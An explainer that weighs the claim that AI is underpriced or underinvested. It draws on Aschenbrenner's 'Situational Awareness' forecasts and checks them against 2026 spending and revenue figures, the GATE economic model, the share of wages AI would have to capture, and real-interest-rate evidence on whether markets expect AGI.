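# The case that AI is underpriced: investors and writers who expect AGI soon

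## What does it mean to say AI is underpriced, and what did "Situational Awareness" predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some investors and writers expect it within a few years and argue that companies and financial markets invest too little in AI. Their critics think current spending, hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centers and power, is a bubble. The best-known argument for investing more is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He later ran a hedge fund of the same name based on that view. People on both sides often treat three different claims as one: that society would gain from spending more on AI, that AI-related assets cost too little, and that a particular trade will make money.

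### Three claims that can come apart

Telling the claims apart takes one idea from finance. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. Present value converts future payments into today's money:

PV = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ and C₂ are the payments an owner can expect after one and two years, and r is the yearly return investors require, which is higher for riskier assets. If r is 10%, $100 due in one year is worth about $91 now, and $100 due in ten years is worth about $39.

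An asset is underpriced if it costs less than the present value of what its owners can expect to receive, allowing for risk. AI is underinvested if society would gain from spending more on it. Owners never receive all of society's gain, since users keep some of it and competition reduces owners' profits further. The share that suppliers keep as profit is called value capture.

Society can invest too little in AI even when AI assets are overpriced. Suppose a company could build a data center for $100 million, and the center would yield benefits with a present value of $300 million over its life. Competition would force prices down, so customers would get $210 million of those benefits and the owners $90 million. Society would come out $200 million ahead, but the builder would lose $10 million, so nobody builds the center. Now suppose an identical center already exists and its shares trade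 for $95 million in total. Those shares are overpriced, because the center is worth only $90 million to its owners.

An investor can also lose everything on an underpriced asset. Suppose the same shares sell for $60 million, and a fund buys them all with $20 million of its own money and $40 million in loans. If the price drops by a third before it recovers, the fund's own money is gone and the lender can force a sale. The fund was right about the value but lost everything because it used leverage (borrowing, or options, to hold more than its own capital would buy) and the price fell first.

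### The trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner's spending forecasts are in the essay's chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. He begins with the training cluster, a group of linked AI chips that a company uses to train a model. By his count, the computing power used in the largest training runs had been roughly tripling every year, which is a tenfold rise every two years.

His baseline is the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Outside estimates put it at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. He counts these as equivalent to 10,000 H100s, the later chip he uses as his unit, and puts the cost at about $500 million. The often-quoted figure of $100 million for GPT-4 covers only renting the chips for a single training run. He argues that a company can't rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that it also needs the chips for experiments,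 failed runs and other models.

Aschenbrenner then extends the trend to 2030. Ten thousand times the computing power would cost $5 trillion at the 2022 price, but he estimates about $1 trillion because he assumes that computation per dollar improves by about 35% a year. He allows one kilowatt of electricity per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking, so 100 million of them would need 100 gigawatts.

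He separately estimated total investment, which includes every company's clusters and the chips for inference (running finished models for users). He expected this total to about double each year, growing more slowly than the largest cluster. He called all the figures in both forecasts rough estimates.

| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost of that cluster | Power of that cluster | World AI investment in the year | All AI power, as share of US electricity production |
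|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% |

Aschenbrenner thought it pretty likely that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar cluster in the last row would be used for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out harder than he expected.

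### Why he expected revenue to follow

Companies will keep spending at this rate only if they expect to profit. As evidence that they would, Aschenbrenner cited OpenAI's run rate (its current revenue scaled up to a full year), which had reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He also argued that every tenfold increase in investment so far had paid for itself, since the billions that Microsoft and OpenAI took in each year would already have covered the $500 million cluster. He still expected investment to run ahead of revenue, because it takes years to get from ordering chips to having a product.

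His milestone was an annual revenue run rate of $100 billion from AI at one big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft. He extrapolated the six-month doubling, "very naively" as he put it, and estimated that a company would get there in mid-2026. To show that the number was not absurd, he used the example of Microsoft Office, which had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect about $140 billion a year. The add-on would be worth that price to an average worker if it saved only a few hours a month.

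Beyond $100 billion, Aschenbrenner based his case on wages. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so he argued that a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could take on much like a new employee, would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster by automating a fraction of their jobs. Economists have modeled the value of automating labor more carefully. Aschenbrenner compared the cluster's cost with the wage bill but did not say how much of those wages would go to the cluster's owners and how much to customers as lower prices. His stated worry was that companies might take years to fit less-than-AGI models into their work, which would delay the revenue.

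Aschenbrenner wrote little about financial markets, mostly in asides. If a big technology company reached the $100 billion mark, he expected stock markets to follow, perhaps with the first company worth $10 trillion, and a corporate bond sale of many hundreds of billions. At the end of the chapter he left readers to work out what this meant for Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, hinting that it was "still not even close to fully priced in". He explained in a note that mainstream analysts put Nvidia's 2025 revenue at perhaps $120–130 billion, while he thought it would obviously pass $200 billion. This argument covers only one year's sales. A claim of underpricing also needs an estimate of later profits and a rate at which to discount them, and the chapter has neither. On interest rates he wrote only that what happens to them "will be interesting", and pointed to work by economists. The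 omission matters because if AI makes investors demand a higher return, each future dollar of AI profit is worth less today.

### Railways, telecoms and gas wells

Aschenbrenner expected AI investment to reach a trillion dollars a year by 2027, or about 3% of US output. The Manhattan and Apollo programs each peaked at 0.4%, but private investors have spent more than that on earlier technologies. Telecom companies put nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars into internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001. British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of a year's national output. The same share of US output would be about $11 trillion over a decade.

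These cases show that private investment can reach the scale he described. But they are poor evidence that AI assets are cheap, and arguably count against it. Railways and fiber-optic cable were worth a great deal to the public, but many who bought shares near the top of each boom lost a lot of money. Users captured much of the value, as the customers do in the data-center example.

He ranked electricity as the biggest physical limit and chips as the second. US electricity generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, utilities commit their power in long contracts, and a new nuclear plant takes ten years. He proposed using natural gas instead. About 1,200 new wells could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster, forty rigs could drill them in under a year, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He thought the main obstacles were permits and climate commitments. He saw more room to expand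 the supply of AI chips, because AI took up less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production. The immediate bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and by 2030 TSMC would need dozens of new factories.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his record up to May 21, 2026, counts his ranking of power above chips among his successes because he made the point before it became the industry consensus. Meta has since ordered ten gas plants for one planned site. But the review also reports that waiting times for the largest gas turbines reached six years, which weakens his proposed remedy. Aschenbrenner had written that the turbines would be the harder part, but also that developers could build the most efficient kind of gas plant in about two years.

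### The dated forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's spending forecast for 2026, $500 billion for the entire world, was too low. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the four companies' results. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

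The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The four companies' capex includes warehouses and ordinary servers, and Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the quarter. The total also leaves out other companies' spending on AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, described AI capex in May 2026 as already approaching $1 trillion. The rate of growth also fits the forecast. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reported that the four companies' total had nearly tripled in two years. "Situational Awareness" predicted that AI investment would rise a little more than threefold over those years, and if non-AI capex grew slowly, AI capex grew faster than the total.

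The spending has reduced the companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined total was $62 billion over the latest four quarters, 70% less than a year before. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter.

Data centers have so far kept almost exactly to Aschenbrenner's schedule. His figure for 2026 was one gigawatt, including cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in operation is the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946. Cooling would add about a fifth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 first by computing power. A June projection put that site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July, compared with Aschenbrenner's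 figure of 1 million. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 0.52 orders of magnitude a year, compared with his figure of 0.5.

Aschenbrenner's prediction for 2028 looks harder to meet. He predicted a 10-gigawatt cluster, and the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that year, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will have 2.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI lists only projects already under construction, so a larger one could still appear, but not much time is left. Several sites might also train one model together. Aschenbrenner called this a key uncertainty, since finding power in a hundred places is much easier than finding it in one.

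AI revenue came later than Aschenbrenner predicted, and to different companies. He had forecast $100 billion at a single big technology company. According to Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Together that makes $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The same article cites an estimate of just under $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market. That leaves less than $100 billion for everyone other than the two labs, so on that estimate neither Microsoft nor Google can have reached $100 billion. Both Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced strong cloud growth in October, which Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, links to demand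 for AI, but cloud sales include much besides AI.

His rounding explains part of the miss. If OpenAI's revenue had doubled every six months from $2 billion in February 2024, it would have reached $64 billion in August 2026, not $100 billion. OpenAI fell short of even $64 billion, while Anthropic, whose revenue hardly figured in anyone's 2024 projections, matched it.

Anthropic's later accounts show how much of such revenue an AI company keeps. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, down from 144% growth the quarter before, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and a charitable program, its margin was 15%. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that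 it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure. More than half of what customers paid therefore went to the companies that supply the computing, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's preference for owning chip makers.

People who have graded the essay agree that spending met or beat his forecasts. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that most of his technical and infrastructure forecasts also did well, but most of his political ones did badly. Congress has not appropriated trillions, the labs have not merged into a national project, and Washington has loosened the export controls he expected it to tighten. The review adds that anyone who read specialist chip research and the presentations of AMD, Nvidia's rival, could have pieced together most of the successful forecasts. That complicates the case that AI is underpriced, because other investors could read the same material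 and trade on it.

People who have graded his predictions disagree about which was the worst miss. One, writing in March 2026, chose his revenue forecast, when the most generous count of revenue was about $60 billion. Five more months of growth made that judgment look harsh. Another, writing at mid-year, chose his prediction that open models, which anyone can download and run, would stop being competitive. Chinese open models were then only three to six months behind the best models, at a fraction of the price. This second miss matters more for what AI companies are worth, because the leaders can't charge as much when a cheaper model is nearly as good. According to Nolan's account of the filing, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

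### Smaller training runs and larger bills

Another problem with the forecast came to light only in December 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this count includes the later stages of training.

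Roughly calculated, GPT-4's 25,000 chips, running for three months at a third of their top speed, would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 is a hundred times as much, or 2 × 10²⁷. Most of the year's Claude models thus used less than a twentieth of that, though Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models may well be above 10²⁶. The biggest run in *Power & grid demand*, a page that republishes Epoch AI's data, is xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, a quarter of Aschenbrenner's figure.

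The clusters arrived on time, but as far as anyone outside the labs can tell, the giant training runs did not. Better algorithms made up much of the shortfall. Aschenbrenner had expected algorithms and training compute each to add half an order of magnitude a year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*.

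If a lab can reach the frontier with a twentieth of the computing, owners of chips or power plants could gain or lose. The lab might buy less computing, and more rivals can afford to follow. Or cheaper capability might bring in so many users that total spending on computing rises anyway. In 2026 it rose. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, by You's estimate, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term computing than under its long contracts, and it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for computing and infrastructure. This is strong evidence that computing is scarce, but weaker evidence that shares of the companies selling it are cheap, because the figures come from a public filing that every buyer and seller of those shares can read.

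## Does the value of automating work justify far more investment than AI gets now?

Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI took over 2% of their work at the same price, it would bring in $1 trillion a year, more than the four largest technology companies plan to spend on equipment in 2026. This is the most common comparison among people who think AI gets too little money. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) used it in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* to introduce their startup, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. They put world wages at around $60 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large".

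The same reasoning now appears in share prospectuses. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told investors in 2026 that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion, according to *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026). Business applications make up about 80% of that sum. The world spends only $5–6 trillion a year on software and IT, so Graylin, a technology executive who thinks the expected windfall is an illusion, concludes that the rest must come from office workers' wages.

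### What a trillion dollars of equipment has to earn

Companies buy equipment once but pay wages every year, so a fair comparison spreads the equipment's cost over its life. Suppose, as an illustration, that companies spend $1 trillion on chips and data centers that last five years, and that investors require a return of 10% a year. The yearly earnings E that would just repay them satisfy

$1 trillion = E/1.1 + E/1.1² + E/1.1³ + E/1.1⁴ + E/1.1⁵

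which makes E about $264 billion. If half of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, the companies need revenue of about $528 billion a year, or about 1% of world wages.

Delays raise the amount the companies need each year, because chips age whether or not customers are ready for them. If earnings start a year late, the companies have four years to recover their money and need $347 billion a year. If earnings start three years late, they have two years and need $767 billion a year.

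The companies will also keep buying equipment. If they spend $1 trillion every year, they will eventually have five years' worth running at once, which would need $2.6 trillion of revenue. Customers will pay less for AI than it saves them, because otherwise they would have no reason to switch. The table shows what share of world wages AI would have to save in each case, depending on how much of the savings customers pay to AI companies.

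| Illustrative case | Revenue needed each year | Customers pay 100% of savings | Customers pay 30% | Customers pay 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion once, earnings on time | $528 billion | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| $1 trillion once, earnings three years late | $1.5 trillion | 3% | 10% | 31% |
| $1 trillion every year, earnings on time | $2.6 trillion | 5% | 18% | 53% |

The case for investing more looks easy to make at 1% of wages, but at 53%, AI would have to replace about half of the world's paid work. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may accept that, but few others will. Even the smaller sums are large for a single country. *The Economics of AI Scale*, by the bond-fund manager PIMCO, considers a hypothetical $1.2 trillion a year of AI revenue, about 4% of US output. If savings on American labor were the only benefit, workers' share of national income would have to fall by four percentage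 points to pay for it.

A company can expect AGI soon and still limit its spending because the revenue may come late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that his hunch was that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. He was less sure how soon the trillions in revenue would follow. Labs have to reserve computing a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and took in $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, answered that he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real country of geniuses.

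Amodei's caution makes sense for a company. But if it went bankrupt, society would lose less than the shareholders, because new owners could keep running its data centers. Fear of bankruptcy can therefore keep spending below the best level for society, even when every company judges its own risk correctly.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the best level of spending

A share of wages says nothing about how fast more spending would bring automation. Epoch AI built an economic model to answer that, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The model has three modules:

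- The AI development module turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- The automation module turns effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each one.
- The macroeconomic module combines human workers, digital workers and other capital to produce the world's output.

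Part of that output pays for more AI, and the cycle repeats. Growth speeds up because companies can add digital workers much faster than the human workforce grows.

The tasks AI can't yet do hold the economy back. GATE adds up the work done on all tasks as

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where Tᵢ is the amount of task i and ρ is the substitution parameter. It is always negative in GATE, so a glut of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another, and the bottleneck tightens as ρ falls further below zero. With ρ at −0.5, an unlimited supply of a third of all tasks would multiply T by only 2.25. The default is −0.65. At that setting, if AI did half of all tasks without limit while human workers stayed in the other half and other capital stayed fixed, output would double. If AI did nine-tenths, output would rise tenfold. Most of the gain comes late, which gives a strong reason to spend heavily now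 and get there sooner.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the GATE model was about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. This is fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centers. It is also far more than the small-share-of-wages argument supports, since on the assumptions of the worked example, one year of such investment would need about $13 trillion of revenue a year, over a quarter of all wages. Investing that much is justified in GATE only because output grows so fast.

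Potlogea and Ho, who helped develop GATE, don't trust its growth forecasts. Its default run predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. Vanguard (2026), the fund manager, expects the US economy to grow 3% that year and calls its own forecast noticeably higher than others. The $25 trillion investment figure comes from the same GATE run, so doubts about the growth figure apply to it too.

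Epoch AI added optional settings to make the results less extreme. One accounts for research benefits that spill over to other companies by treating each dollar of research as worth ten cents to the investor. On its own, this setting barely changed the investment result for 2025. Another makes investors unsure how far automation will go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. With both settings on, the best level of investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still some $16 trillion.

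Potlogea and Ho admit they can't fully explain the gap between these figures and real spending. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, follow the crowd, or know something the model leaves out, such as the cost of robots for physical work. Potlogea and Ho conclude only that the results should move people somewhat toward thinking the world invests too little. Epoch AI later acknowledged in its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* that GATE still needed calibration against real-world data.

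### A planner is not a shareholder

GATE calculates the level of investment that a benevolent planner would choose to maximize the value of everyone's present and future consumption. If AI halves the price of legal advice, the planner counts the clients' savings in full, while the AI company's shareholders count only its fees. The model has no competing companies, share prices, wages or interest rates. Its results therefore support the claim that AI gets too little investment, but can't by themselves show that any AI asset is underpriced.

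The research-spillover setting doesn't close this gap, because it lowers only the apparent payoff from research. The planner still counts the full social benefit of chips and data centers. So the setting's small effect on investment in 2025 is only weak evidence of whether the owners of those data centers would make money.

In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called GATE impressive but raised several problems. He noted that, except for the effects of research spillovers, a competitive economy with sufficiently complete markets would make the same choices as the planner. But even in that economy, competition would push investment up until the last dollar earned only the return investors require, so new buyers of AI assets would not find them underpriced.

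Golub also questioned whether AI research is underfunded. Developers don't bear all the harm from dangers such as losing control of weapons, and a winner-take-all race can push them to spend too much. He thought GATE's fixed value of ρ was another important weakness. An AI that handles routine work for an expert today might supervise or replace the expert later, and GATE can't represent that change.

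Society can gain even when investors overvalue shares. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which inflated share prices fund AI equipment that permanently raises output, even though the prices later fall.

### What the spending reveals about companies' beliefs

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from actual spending and work out what would justify it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on equipment and buildings in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter use $755 billion for 2026 and their own estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. They assume that the companies build until one more data center would just break even. They also assume that the capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity, so growth in capital shows how much more productive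 the companies think they have become.

If equipment lasts four years and $155 billion a year was just enough to replace what wore out, the companies began with $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2.45 trillion, enough to replace worn-out equipment and make the stock about 2.7 times as large. AI-sector productivity must therefore have risen to about 2.7 times its old level, a 170% increase.

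That boom alone would add about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. If two more of the same size followed, output would be 58 points higher. The 25% chance given to this outcome is an assumption. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes the 5-point case as the most useful for decisions because the others depend on speculative further booms.

Wachter and Wachter say that their method measures what managers believe and can't establish that the boom is real. The same method would have found a boom in telecoms in 2000. Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles, writes in an essay accompanying Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, that telecom companies justified their fiber-optic networks by saying internet traffic doubled every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Companies may also overbuild because each expects to beat the others.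 The implied rise in productivity, calculated separately for each company, ranges from twofold at Amazon to sixfold at Oracle. These companies serve overlapping markets, so their expectations may not all be right.

The error could also go the other way, since cautious managers may spend less than they should. But the paper can't show whether AI shares are cheap, because it assumes that new investment is made up to the point where the last data center earns its owners only the return they require.

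### Who keeps the savings

AI may sell for far less than the wages of people who do the same work. Suppose AI can do $100 worth of legal work using $2 of computing. A company with no rivals could charge almost $100. If several companies had equally good models, competition would push the price down toward $2, and clients would save almost $98. The wage bill is therefore an upper limit on what AI companies could charge for today's work, and the more they compete, the further below it their prices would fall.

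Graylin's evidence suggests they won't get very close. In spring 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for its V4 Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. By his account, the price of a given quality of AI falls more than tenfold each year. Usage could grow fast enough to offset the falling prices. It was still growing in 2026, but he expects demand to level off eventually, as energy use per person did in rich countries.

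Graylin also cites a study he co-wrote of AI projects at 51 companies. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents worked on their own and passed only the hard cases to people. Graylin argues that the companies using AI got the benefit rather than the labs. The study does show that results depended more on the customer's organization than on the model, but a productivity figure doesn't measure how customer and supplier divided the money.

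Vanguard makes a similar argument from history. Factories that could stay open day and night gained more from electricity than the power companies did, and suburban developers gained more from cars than carmakers did. Vanguard therefore prefers shares in businesses likely to use AI, such as those in health care and financial services.

The short life of chips cuts into profits as well. Chancellor points out that Google and Microsoft assumed in 2020 that their servers would last three years, and by 2025 had raised the assumption to six. The change raises reported profits without bringing in any cash. In the worked example, $1 trillion of equipment has to earn $230 billion a year if it lasts six years and $402 billion if it lasts three.

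Amodei thinks the labs can keep healthy profits because only a few companies can afford to build the best models, and those models differ enough that customers don't treat them as interchangeable. When a few firms each decide how much to produce, which economists call a Cournot market, prices stay above cost. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half of that computing serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion.

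Patel objected that the three leading labs were losing money. Amodei replied that each model earns back more than it cost, and that a lab loses money because it is already spending several times as much on the next one. His argument depends on customers continuing to pay extra for the best model, so cheap open models are the most direct threat to it. He also has an interest in investors believing the argument.

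Chip makers and data-center owners are better protected from a price war between labs, as long as the labs keep buying. AGI believers add that no one can build computing fast enough. When Patel pressed Amodei on why he hadn't ordered $10 trillion of it, Amodei answered that the world couldn't produce that much. He estimated that the industry would add 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this figure would roughly triple each year. At his rough cost of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, spending would reach several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, which he thought was about what Patel's wage argument implied.

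Amodei also said that labs profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it. Underinvestment can therefore make AI assets more profitable. Owners of existing data centers do best when they are right about AI and others build too little, because they can then charge more for computing. That extra profit would disappear if the world invested $25 trillion a year, as GATE recommends, because computing would become plentiful and its price would fall.

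### Is the good news already in the price?

Scarcity helps a buyer only if the price doesn't already reflect it. Cisco, which made internet equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its shares then fell by more than 85% and took until December 2025 to recover, although the internet grew as much as its supporters had hoped. Graylin says Cisco's revenue kept growing, but Chancellor lists it among the hardware companies whose revenue collapsed once customers stopped building. Chancellor's account makes Cisco a closer warning for chip makers, which also depend on other companies' construction plans.

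Vanguard says that the share prices of large US technology companies already assume much of AI's upside, but doesn't calculate how much. Grantham and Chancellor report that in January 2026 US shares cost 40 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. This ratio has averaged 17.6 since 1880 and was higher only at the peak of the internet bubble. Grantham's firm, GMO, has studied more than 300 bubbles and finds that until this one, share prices in large developed markets always fell back to their earlier trend.

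Their timing has been poor so far. In January, Chancellor suspected that the investment boom might be close to its end, but the largest companies then nearly doubled their spending. He also put AI revenue for the year at less than $50 billion, but by August OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at more than twice that rate. Neither mistake refutes the claim that shares cost too much, since bubbles can last for years.

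A high price-to-earnings ratio can't show on its own whether investors have allowed for AGI. Suppose shares would be worth 20 times earnings without AGI and 200 times with it. Leaving aside risk and interest rates, a price of 40 times earnings would imply about an 11% chance of AGI, and someone who put the chance at 50% would find shares very cheap. But if competition passed most of the gains to customers, shares might be worth only 60 times earnings with AGI, and the same price would imply a 50% chance.

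## Do market prices ignore AGI, and how have people who expect it soon invested?

Share prices depend on how much profit companies will keep, so they can't easily show whether investors expect AGI. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at government bonds instead. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all public information. They posted the piece on the forum of Effective Altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and thanked Aschenbrenner, among others, for comments.

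Their argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. Either belief makes lenders scarce, so borrowers have to pay more:

r = ρ + σg

r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, ρ is impatience (including the chance of dying), and σ measures how much people want to even out their spending between lean years and rich ones. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the post's benchmark for "transformative AI", gives 31%. Real rates had never passed 5% in the post's data.

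Chow and colleagues also built a version of the model that allows for uncertainty about 30% growth. They used a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that implied a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and assumed a 15% chance that such AI would kill everyone. The model's 30-year real rate rose from 2.8% without AI to 5.9%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years added 13 percentage points. The risk of extinction made little difference to the 30-year rate, which was 6.3% if transformative AI was certain to kill everyone and 5.8% if it was certain not to. The actual US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

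Either markets were right and AGI was far off, or they were wrong and investors could profit from the mistake. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A 30-year zero-coupon bond makes one payment, at the end, so a promise of $100 costs

100/(1.03)³⁰ = $41.20 at a yield of 3%, and 100/(1.04)³⁰ = $30.83 at 4%

The one-point rise costs the owner 25%. An investor who had sold the bond short (borrowed it and sold it, planning to buy it back at a lower price) would gain about as much.

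*No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the same forum, objects that this trade ties up money until it is no use to the investor, who will be either dead or too rich to care once AGI arrives. Investors who expect AGI would therefore spend more instead, and there are too few of them to move interest rates. Chow and colleagues answer that the trade pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen years before AGI. They admit that it can fail if rates fall first and the investor can't keep the position open, or if AI takes over so suddenly that markets never react.

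### What interest rates showed by late 2026

The link between growth and interest rates has some support. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth. They used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecaster surveys covering 89 countries. Earlier studies, which mostly had to estimate expected inflation from past data, had found a weak or even negative link. The evidence linking extinction risk to interest rates is indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

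Real rates have risen a lot since the post appeared. In August 2026 the US government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). A 30-year zero-coupon version bought at the end of 2022 would have lost roughly a quarter of its value after inflation by then, so a short seller would have done well.

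The share of the rise that can be attributed to AI depends partly on the starting date. In the 2023 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate. The rate rose 1.4 points after the end of 2022. If AI caused all of that rise, the model implies that investors put the chance a little above 20%. But the rate also rose two points during 2022, and if AI caused that rise too, the implied chance is above 45%.

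AI probably didn't cause all of the rise in interest rates. Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were more plausible causes of the 2022 rise, and Tipswatch attributes the 2026 rise mostly to an inflation shock. A Reuters columnist attributes more of the rise to AI, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI capital spending over five years and hopes of a long rise in productivity. Heavy borrowing for data centers can raise interest rates even if the companies are wrong about AGI.

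Real yields can also rise when investors lose confidence in AI. In November 2026 investors sold AI shares and worried that data-center spending would slow. They cut their ten-year US inflation forecast from 2.36% to 2.15%, and inflation-linked bonds did worse than ordinary government bonds by the widest margin since 2022, as 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) reported. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

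Halperin still thinks markets don't expect anything like a singularity. In September, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported his rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real interest rates. He argues that real rates would be near 10% if investors believed the lab leaders who talk of 5% or 10% growth or more. He was more cautious in March on the podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), where he said that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. Rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't expect 30% growth within a decade, but weak evidence that they don't expect AGI that raises growth only to 5% because physical work and regulation hold it back. The milder case could still make AI companies very profitable.

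### Why yields fell when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined Treasury yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. If impressive releases were leading investors to believe in AGI, yields should have risen.

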